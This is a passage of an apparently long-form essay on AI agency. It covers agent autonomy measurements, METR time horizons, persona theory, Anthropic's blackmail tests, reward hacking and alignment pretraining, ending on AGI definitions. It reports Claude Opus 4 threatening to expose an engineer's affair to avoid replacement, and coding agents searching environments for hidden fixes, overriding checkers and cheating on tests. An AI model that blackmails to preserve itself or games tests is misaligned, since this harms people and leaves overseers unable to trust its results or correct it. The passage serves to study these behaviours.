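Li tried to estimate the human share of activity from the timing of posts. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat timer wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt their agents at irregular times. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap.

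For example, two invented accounts each make six posts, with five gaps between them. The regular account's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. Their mean is 4 hours and their standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 0.63 ÷ 4, or about 0.16. The erratic account's gaps are ½, ½, 1, 2 and 16 hours. Their mean is also 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 6 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.5. Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and leaves accounts in between unclassified.

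Two versions of the paper appeared five days apart, with very different shares:

| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Accounts that posted or commented | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts an account needed for a score | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts scored | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Below 0.5 ("autonomous") | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 ("human-influenced") | 36.8% | 54.8% |

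The later version covers fourteen days and leaves out the times of comments, which agents often write in response to others. Its figures are preferable, but they describe only the 18% of accounts that posted at least five times. In Li's first version, accounts with irregular timing also had more promotional content and more often belonged to owners with no followers, which helped support the method. Neither association was statistically significant in the larger sample.

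Li used the security breach as a check. The paper says the breach took the site down for 44 hours, though the times in its methods section imply about 68. The restart on 3 February cancelled every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li interprets as a sign that human-run accounts returned first.

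This check is weaker than it looks. Li compares the 87.7% with an overall share of 36.9%, which matches the first version of the paper, but the second version gives 54.8%. The check is also partly circular, because an account that posted on both sides of the shutdown has a gap of about two days in its record, and one such gap is enough to make a regular account look erratic. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score above 1.4. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown. Li also reports that 47.9% of active accounts were regular between 3 and 6 February, and explains this by saying that heartbeat agents resumed before the human operators did. The two explanations contradict each other, yet Li counts both results in the method's favour.

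Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six popular themes. Three of the themes, consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency, began with irregular accounts. The anti-human manifestos began with an account in the middle band, and the originators of the other two themes had posted too little to be scored. None of the four scored originators was clearly regular, but this could easily be chance, because only about 15% of scored accounts were regular and four picked at random would include none of them about half the time.

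The other evidence on origins is that the themes became rarer after the restart. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, and content about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Li concludes that people had been keeping these themes going. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own suggestions, fell further than consciousness or Crustafarianism did, so a decline doesn't show that people wrote the content. Li's remarks on style don't show this either. For example, Li suggests that the absurd humour of the Church of Molt looks human-written, but language models readily write absurd humour.

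People were probably involved in much of what went viral. The evidence for this is mainly Stewart's tracing and how easily anyone could post. The timing data are weaker evidence of it than the paper's title implies. Li did the work in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools to process the data, and warns that errors may remain.

### What timing can and cannot reveal

Even a flawless version of the method would struggle with irregular accounts, because an agent can post irregularly without human involvement. Moltbook's agents could decide not to post each time they woke, which lengthened the gap between posts. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts at random on a fraction q of its wakings. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − q). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, which puts it in the unclassified group, and it would have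 to post on more than three-quarters of its wakings to score below 0.5. More selective agents therefore appear less autonomous, which is the wrong result if autonomy includes choosing when to act.

Regular timing reveals a timer, but not its purpose or who wrote the agent's instructions. A user could write "you are the prophet of a new religion" in the personality file and leave the agent running. It would then preach every four hours and be classified as autonomous, even though the user chose its subject. The timer may not be the heartbeat, either. Li's regular accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while one post every four hours would make six, so many of them were probably running on some other schedule. Four accounts that Li believes a single person controlled by script produced 32% of all comments collected up to 5 February, typically commenting on the same post within about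 twelve seconds of one another. These comments were spam, but they took less human attention per message than anything else on the site.

Other researchers set aside who was typing and asked whether the agents interacted meaningfully, and found that they mostly did not. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human networks. Li also cites an early study by Lin and colleagues in which about a third of messages were copies of popular templates. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, analysed 47,000 agents and found much self-reflection, formulaic replies and conversations that faded quickly, although each reply made sense next to the one before it. Zhang, Mei and colleagues followed 27,269 agents for nine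 days in *Agents in the Wild*, whose full title includes the phrase "illusion of sociality".

The loop accounts for much of this shallowness. An agent that wakes, reads whatever is at the top of the page, replies and goes dormant has no particular reason to return to an earlier conversation unless its files or a notification bring it back. The same models might have had longer exchanges on a site with different software. So the shallowness is evidence that no society had formed on Moltbook, but not that language models can't sustain an exchange. The Fermat agents worked together for eleven days once they had a shared map of the project.

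### How much independence people give their agents

Moltbook was a stunt, and most people use agents for work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures "turn duration" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. This is the time from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models cannot be the whole explanation. Users may also have become more trusting or more ambitious, and the product was improving.

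Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check every step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures compare people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

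The agent also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude does this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic comes close to describing this as the model restraining its own autonomy, but the company also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the decision to stop is partly one its designers made months earlier.

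Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for simple work (87%). Claude made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower.

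Use has increased since then. A later Anthropic study, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure includes time spent reading and directing, so it measures how much people rely on the agent rather than how long it runs unattended.

### METR's time horizon

The most quoted figure in arguments about AI autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed on 50% of attempts. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

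To find a task's length, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, β is how steeply success falls as t grows, and h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. On the same curve, the horizon for any success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), as METR (2026) states in a note on its modelling assumptions. For a hypothetical model with h at 4 hours and β at 1, the 80% horizon is 4 × ¼, or one hour. If β were 0.5, it would be 15 minutes.

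A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

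The estimates below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. They predate METR's March correction of an error in its fitting method. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, a METR researcher who had predicted in January that time horizons would take until the end of the year to reach about 24 hours.

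| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

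A different weakness appeared in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model had cheated. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

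In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025.

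For the update, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, and the models did poorly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore applies to work whose success a program can check, and it would be a mistake to assume that it also applies to choosing what to work on.

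Two reanalyses have tested METR's method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published in November, included the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

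Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR's human testers are like new contractors who don't know the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons at an 80% success rate with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam extrapolated them from a separate index of capability, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

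### Why a hard task need not mean a long run

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. METR explains in its FAQ that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, so a one-week horizon does not mean a week of unsupervised work. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code more quickly and need to look up less.

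The time an agent spends running can differ widely from the time a person would need for the same task. A model might take twenty minutes to write a program that would take an engineer five hours. An OpenClaw agent may run unsupervised for a month on jobs that would each take a person two minutes, such as reading a page and writing a comment. These short jobs do not add up to a long task, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In METR's sense, each step of a long task depends on what came before, as when debugging a system in which every repair uncovers a new fault.

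METR's agents also work under different conditions from Claude Code. They run without human interaction and nothing depends on the result, so they never wait for permission to take a risky action such as deleting a customer's files. Claude Code users approve actions, interrupt the agent and answer its questions, each of which ends or delays a turn. Users may also be unwilling to leave an agent alone on a task it has an even chance of failing.

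Anthropic compares a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The comparison does little to support that conclusion, because if Claude can finish a job that takes a person five hours in half an hour, it needs a turn of only half an hour, however much its user trusts it. Anthropic's internal use of Claude provides better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

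## How training produces behaviour that looks like having goals

The harness determines when an agent wakes, but whether the model then writes like a convert or a schemer depends on its weights, and so on its training. Training can produce such behaviour in two ways. First, pretraining on human text teaches a model to simulate characters who want things, and post-training determines which character the user meets. Second, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including strategies that nobody specified or wanted.

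### A character drawn from text

A model that predicts human writing well has to predict how the people in it behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. A persona is a character, with typical traits and aims, that a model can simulate in this way.

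Even a base model will work as a crude assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript of a helpful assistant talking to a user, since the most likely continuation is another helpful reply. Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's research blog, think post-training leaves this basic picture unchanged. They claim that pretraining enables a language model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, "the Assistant", which is what users mainly deal with. On this view, the Assistant's apparent wishes belong to that persona, as a fictional character's ambition belongs to the character. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is not new, but they have gathered the evidence for it.

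The best evidence for the persona account comes from models trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. These models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, which a bad coding habit alone would not explain. The persona account explains it by treating each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, since someone who sabotages a user's code is probably malicious in other ways. The account also implies that the effect should disappear if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, because the Assistant is then only doing what they asked, and it does disappear even though the code is the same.

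Researchers examined the internals of one of these badly behaved models, a version of GPT-4o, and found a feature that largely controlled the harmful behaviour. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. So the extra training seems to have steered the model toward a type of character it could already simulate.

Marks and colleagues also point to odd things assistants say. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a half-sentence about a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Claude's post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded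 an interest in paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention them. The researchers had supplied the premise of a secret goal, though, so the example shows where the model finds material to complete such a sentence, not that it had a goal to hide.

Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any human character. Models with advanced mathematical ability have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has denied, then affirmed, that 3 + 5 = 8 in a single answer. Marks and colleagues reply that these models are trying to simulate a sensible assistant and failing, as an author's ignorance can spoil a character. This reply is reasonable, but the theory becomes hard to refute if human-like behaviour confirms it and any other behaviour counts as a bug. The insecure-code experiments are a stricter test, because the theory implies that one set of training examples will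 corrupt the model's wider behaviour and a nearly identical set will not.

### Whether anything behind the character has aims

If the persona account is complete, understanding the Assistant's character is enough to understand all of the system's goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it is complete, and describe several views of what else might produce that behaviour.

| View | What produces the Assistant's words | Aims beyond the Assistant's own |
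|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral simulator that runs the character | None |
| Router | A simple learned mechanism that switches between characters | Limited: the switching can serve an end that no character has |
| Actor | Another human-like persona, playing the part of the Assistant | Possibly, if the actor distorts the part to suit itself |
| Narrative | A simulated story in which the Assistant appears | Ambiguous: the plot can turn in a direction no character planned |
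| Shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) | An alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask | Yes, and they may be inscrutable |

The router view is the least familiar. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies. Or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020, so the denial is honest. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive the user, but a researcher who examined each character for dishonesty would find none.

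Two experiments bear on the choice between these views. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with what looked like the contents of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might. A hidden agent with steady aims of its own would probably leave more trace in such text. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote a user's message promising one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue. In one case, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The pattern held across 50 variants, while the base model usually gave near even odds.

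The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. That rules out the strictest view, that post-training leaves the model a pure predictor of text. But the result is still compatible with the shoggoth view, since the model itself could have acquired the preferences, and with the operating system view, since the character's traits could have spread to everything the model simulates.

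Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, without drawing on a persona. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned to play to win with no human examples. For language models, Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse the personas a model already has, because adapting them is easier than building something new. They add that this reason may weaken as post-training grows, though they noticed no weakening during 2025.

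### The blackmail tests

The best-known case of an AI apparently acting for itself comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model in 2025. The model played an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

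Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed. Earlier models also made the threat, but less often.

The 84% rate is high partly because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic also looked for hidden goals through interviews, simulated temptations and reviews of actual use, and found no coherent ones. When the model departed from its usual helpfulness, its behaviour did not point to any one goal across situations. The rate therefore measures how the model responds to a particular predicament,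 and is poor evidence of a lasting wish to survive.

In a sample of reasoning from a later version of the test, the model wrote of "my primary goal of serving American interests", noted that decommissioning would end its ability to serve them, and concluded that it should use the affair as leverage. Researchers assign the goal in tests of this kind, but the argument that the model must survive to pursue it, and the willingness to blackmail someone, came from the model.

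### Tracing the blackmail to its source

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated where that willingness came from. They began with three hypotheses:

1. Anthropic's training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was accidentally rewarding acts like this.
2. Other parts of the training, meant to improve capability, had generalised badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations it did not cover the model fell back on tendencies from pretraining.

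Anthropic now thinks that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for Claude 4's behaviour in the blackmail test. The great majority of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but in the test the model was an agent that read and sent email. According to the system card, Anthropic had also mistakenly left out the only training dataset containing harmful standing instructions, which partly explained why early versions of Opus 4 obeyed such instructions so readily.

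In a related test, where the temptation was to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. One would expect this if safety training had improved the Claude character without changing the model's general picture of AI systems. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so even for that character the improvement had not fully extended to this situation.

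Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change that general picture by training a base model on invented stories about AI systems that behave well. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than a comparison model given the same later training. They also tried various additions to the later training. The first four rows below show averages over three tests of Claude Sonnet 4, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers blackmail alone in a different experiment, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

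| What the researchers added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 22% | 3% |
| A set of those reasoned examples nearly three times as large | 22% | about 1% |
| Examples of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about admirable AI | 65% | 19% |

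Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The advice examples are the most informative because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Although these examples looked nothing like the tests, training on them worked as well as training on examples that closely resembled the tests, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much text. Most of the benefit depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

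This is good evidence that better training can fill the gap, but it does not by itself show what caused the misbehaviour. The case against the rival hypotheses rests largely on training runs that used tasks targeting harmlessness, in which misbehaviour fell and earlier gains persisted. Those runs are evidence against the idea that safety training was itself rewarding blackmail, but much weaker evidence about whether capability training had contributed.

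*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter public account, reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. The zeros are less informative than they look because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Newer models' training data may also have included descriptions of the test, which became famous. Pretraining for the models used in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments finished before Anthropic published its full study of the scenario, so the reductions in the table are better evidence than the zeros.

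Such contamination has happened before. Anthropic had earlier published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which a model was told that a fictional chicken company called Jones Foods was involved in its training. The transcripts ended up in Opus 4's pretraining data. When an early version of Opus 4 was asked how it was and prompted to reason in the experiment's format, its reasoning included a reminder to prioritise the interests of Jones Foods. Further training mostly removed this behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on related tests for that model.

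### The claim that science fiction did it

Kutasov and colleagues used stories that were not about blackmail or anything resembling the tests, along with separate training examples that resembled the tests but were not stories. The Next Web (2026) merged the two when it described the remedy as a dataset in which fictional AI characters face the same kinds of predicament and choose better. It also discussed the behaviour as an AI playing the part of an evil AI, which fits the popular account that Claude blackmailed people because it had read too many stories about evil machines.

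Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned what to expect of AI from science fiction, but they didn't test this by removing science fiction from the pretraining data. The blackmail scenario, with its affair and incriminating emails, also resembles an office thriller. The experiment with names cannot separate the influence of science fiction from that of thrillers, because the character was an AI in every version. The technical work supports the narrower claim that pretrained tendencies returned where safety training gave too little guidance, but it doesn't show which texts those tendencies came from.

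According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), real chatbots in pretraining text overwhelmingly behave well, while discussion of future superintelligent systems focuses on how they might go wrong. A model could infer from either kind of text how an AI is supposed to act.

### Experiments on pretraining text

The direct way to test the influence of such text is to change it and train a model from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9% of the total. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving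 badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what its developers would want). One scenario asks whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in one set of scenarios but did not cover a second set, based on textbooks, which the researchers used to test whether any effect would spread.

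| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues conclude that discussion of AI in pretraining data can be self-fulfilling, whether it describes good or bad behaviour. The evidence is much stronger for good behaviour. Examples of AI behaving well moved the score far from chance on both sets of questions. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour did no worse than random guessing, which would score 50% on two-option questions, and the stories made no difference on the held-back questions. Removing material about AI also helped, which is the closest thing to evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm. But the filter removed news and safety research as well as fiction,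 so this experiment also can't isolate the effect of science fiction.

The effect of the good examples persisted after post-training. When both models had received identical post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

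Tice and colleagues also added novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but these helped far less than the documents about specific high-stakes choices. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did get useful results from fiction. The difference may be due to the size of the models or to Anthropic's stories, which spelled out the characters' reasons. Tice and colleagues' documents may also have worked so well because they resembled the test questions. Their results all come from multiple-choice answers by small models, each trained once, and the post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks that leading laboratories now use.

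### Reward for the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning in which a program scores a model's attempts is the other route to behaviour that looks like having goals. The program can score only what its designers managed to measure. NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model arrives at an unintended solution that earns a high reward. This is also called reward gaming.

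The boat-racing program mentioned earlier is the classic example. In 2016, OpenAI described how it had trained the program to maximise the game's score. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20% more on average than human players.

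Coding agents now do something similar with software tests. In a typical training task, developers take a real project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, ask the model to fix the bug, and reward the model if hidden tests pass. If developers set up the task carelessly, they leave the original fix in the project's stored history, where a model can find and copy it.

Training would strengthen the habit of searching for a stored answer, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that honest work solves a hard problem 20% of the time, that searching succeeds 90% of the time, and that the model starts by searching in one attempt out of ten. In 1,000 attempts, the 900 honest ones produce 180 successes and the 100 searches produce 90, a third of the total. If the model is repeatedly trained to imitate its successful attempts, it will search a third of the time after one round, 69% after two and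 91% after three. On an easy problem, where honest work also succeeds 90% of the time, the share would stay at a tenth. Searching becomes more common on the hard problem even if no one tells the model to look for the answer and it has no prior wish to cheat.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models still search for an existing fix when none is available. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, after cutting off the internet and removing later changes from the projects' histories. Nearly every model searched anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. A DeepSeek model working on a Linux fault searched the disk for another copy of the code, looked for deleted versions in the project's history, tried to reach the Linux website and checked the software caches. It wrote that this was "a benchmark setup" and that the fix might still be present.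 When these searches failed, it wrote "No output, no network. Fine" and chose its own plan. Only Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts that Gui counted as cheating.

Gui thinks the models learned to search as a shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. Judging by the invented numbers, that explanation fits the concentration of searches on hard tasks, but Gui did not have access to the models' training. A stuck engineer might also look for a published fix, and an ordinary user might be grateful. The searches count as cheating because the test was meant to measure problem-solving. Looking for the hidden tests is harder to excuse than looking for a published fix.

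Controlled experiments link goal-like behaviour to training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in coding environments where cheating earned reward. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on one set rose from 3% to 38%. They also trained versions that had first learned a constitution with an explicit rule against gaming evaluations. Those versions learned to cheat on the coding tasks too, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution. On those tasks, later reward overcame the character that earlier training had selected, but on short writing tasks unlike the coding environments, these versions still cheated less than the original model.

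In all these cases, the designers wanted a finished race or a repaired program but rewarded points or passed tests, and the behaviour reflects the reward. Every proper repair passes the tests, so the mismatch can go unnoticed until a model finds a way to pass them without repairing the program. The resulting behaviour can look very much like pursuing a goal, because when one approach fails the model tries another way to get the same result, even though neither the user nor the designers wanted it to seek that result.

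### What an origin in training does not settle

If a model was playing a part or doing what the reward taught it, that is a good reason to reject the idea that it has spontaneously developed a will to live. Whether a trained goal could still be the system's own is a separate question, discussed earlier. People often treat these explanations as reassuring, but they do not show that the behaviour is harmless. A model playing a character can send real email if the harness gives it an email tool, and knowing that the threat was a plausible continuation of the text would not help the engineer who received it.

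Behaviour learned in training can persist through later training. The effects of Tice and colleagues' documents lasted through post-training, and the good habits that Kutasov and colleagues instilled lasted through reinforcement learning. Both results concern desirable behaviour, but there is no obvious reason only desirable behaviour should last.

Trained behaviour can also spread beyond the situations that produced it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a toy number task in which they could cheat by overriding the program that checked their answers. One model's cheating rate on ordinary coding problems then rose from 4% to 41%, although it cheated there in a different way, by writing programs that simply returned the answers to the visible tests. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that such shortcuts become more frequent as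 models become more capable. Good behaviour can spread too, as it did when the advice examples reduced blackmail.

Developers can train away behaviour that training produced, as Anthropic apparently did with the blackmail, but they have to notice it first. Khursheed and colleagues found that automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models that had learned the constitution than by the original model.

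## Criteria based on breadth of performance

AlphaZero and a coding agent both owe their behaviour to training, but AlphaZero plays three board games, while the agent can repair a database, draft a contract and explain either one in Portuguese. One way to turn that difference into a criterion is to list many kinds of task, test the system on each as it stands, and require it to meet a set standard across a set range of them. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish criteria of this sort, which are based on what a system can already do, from those based on what it can learn to do.

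### Levels of AGI

A single scale of "intelligence" mixes up how many things a system can do (breadth) with how well it does them (depth). *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates the two separately. It grades depth by comparing a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill, and labels breadth as either narrow or general.

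| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero | None |

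A general system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), level 2 is the one that matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and no public system had reached it based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

Morris and colleagues rate depth and breadth separately, so Deep Blue can outrank ChatGPT on depth without being any closer to AGI. Their scheme is less helpful on breadth, because it doesn't list which tasks count and has only two columns, narrow and general. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, which makes it broader than Deep Blue, yet both are classed as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use five levels of generality, from specialised to general-purpose systems, but this still leaves open which tasks to count.

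### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory by giving people many tests and grouping tests on which the same people tended to do well.

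| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
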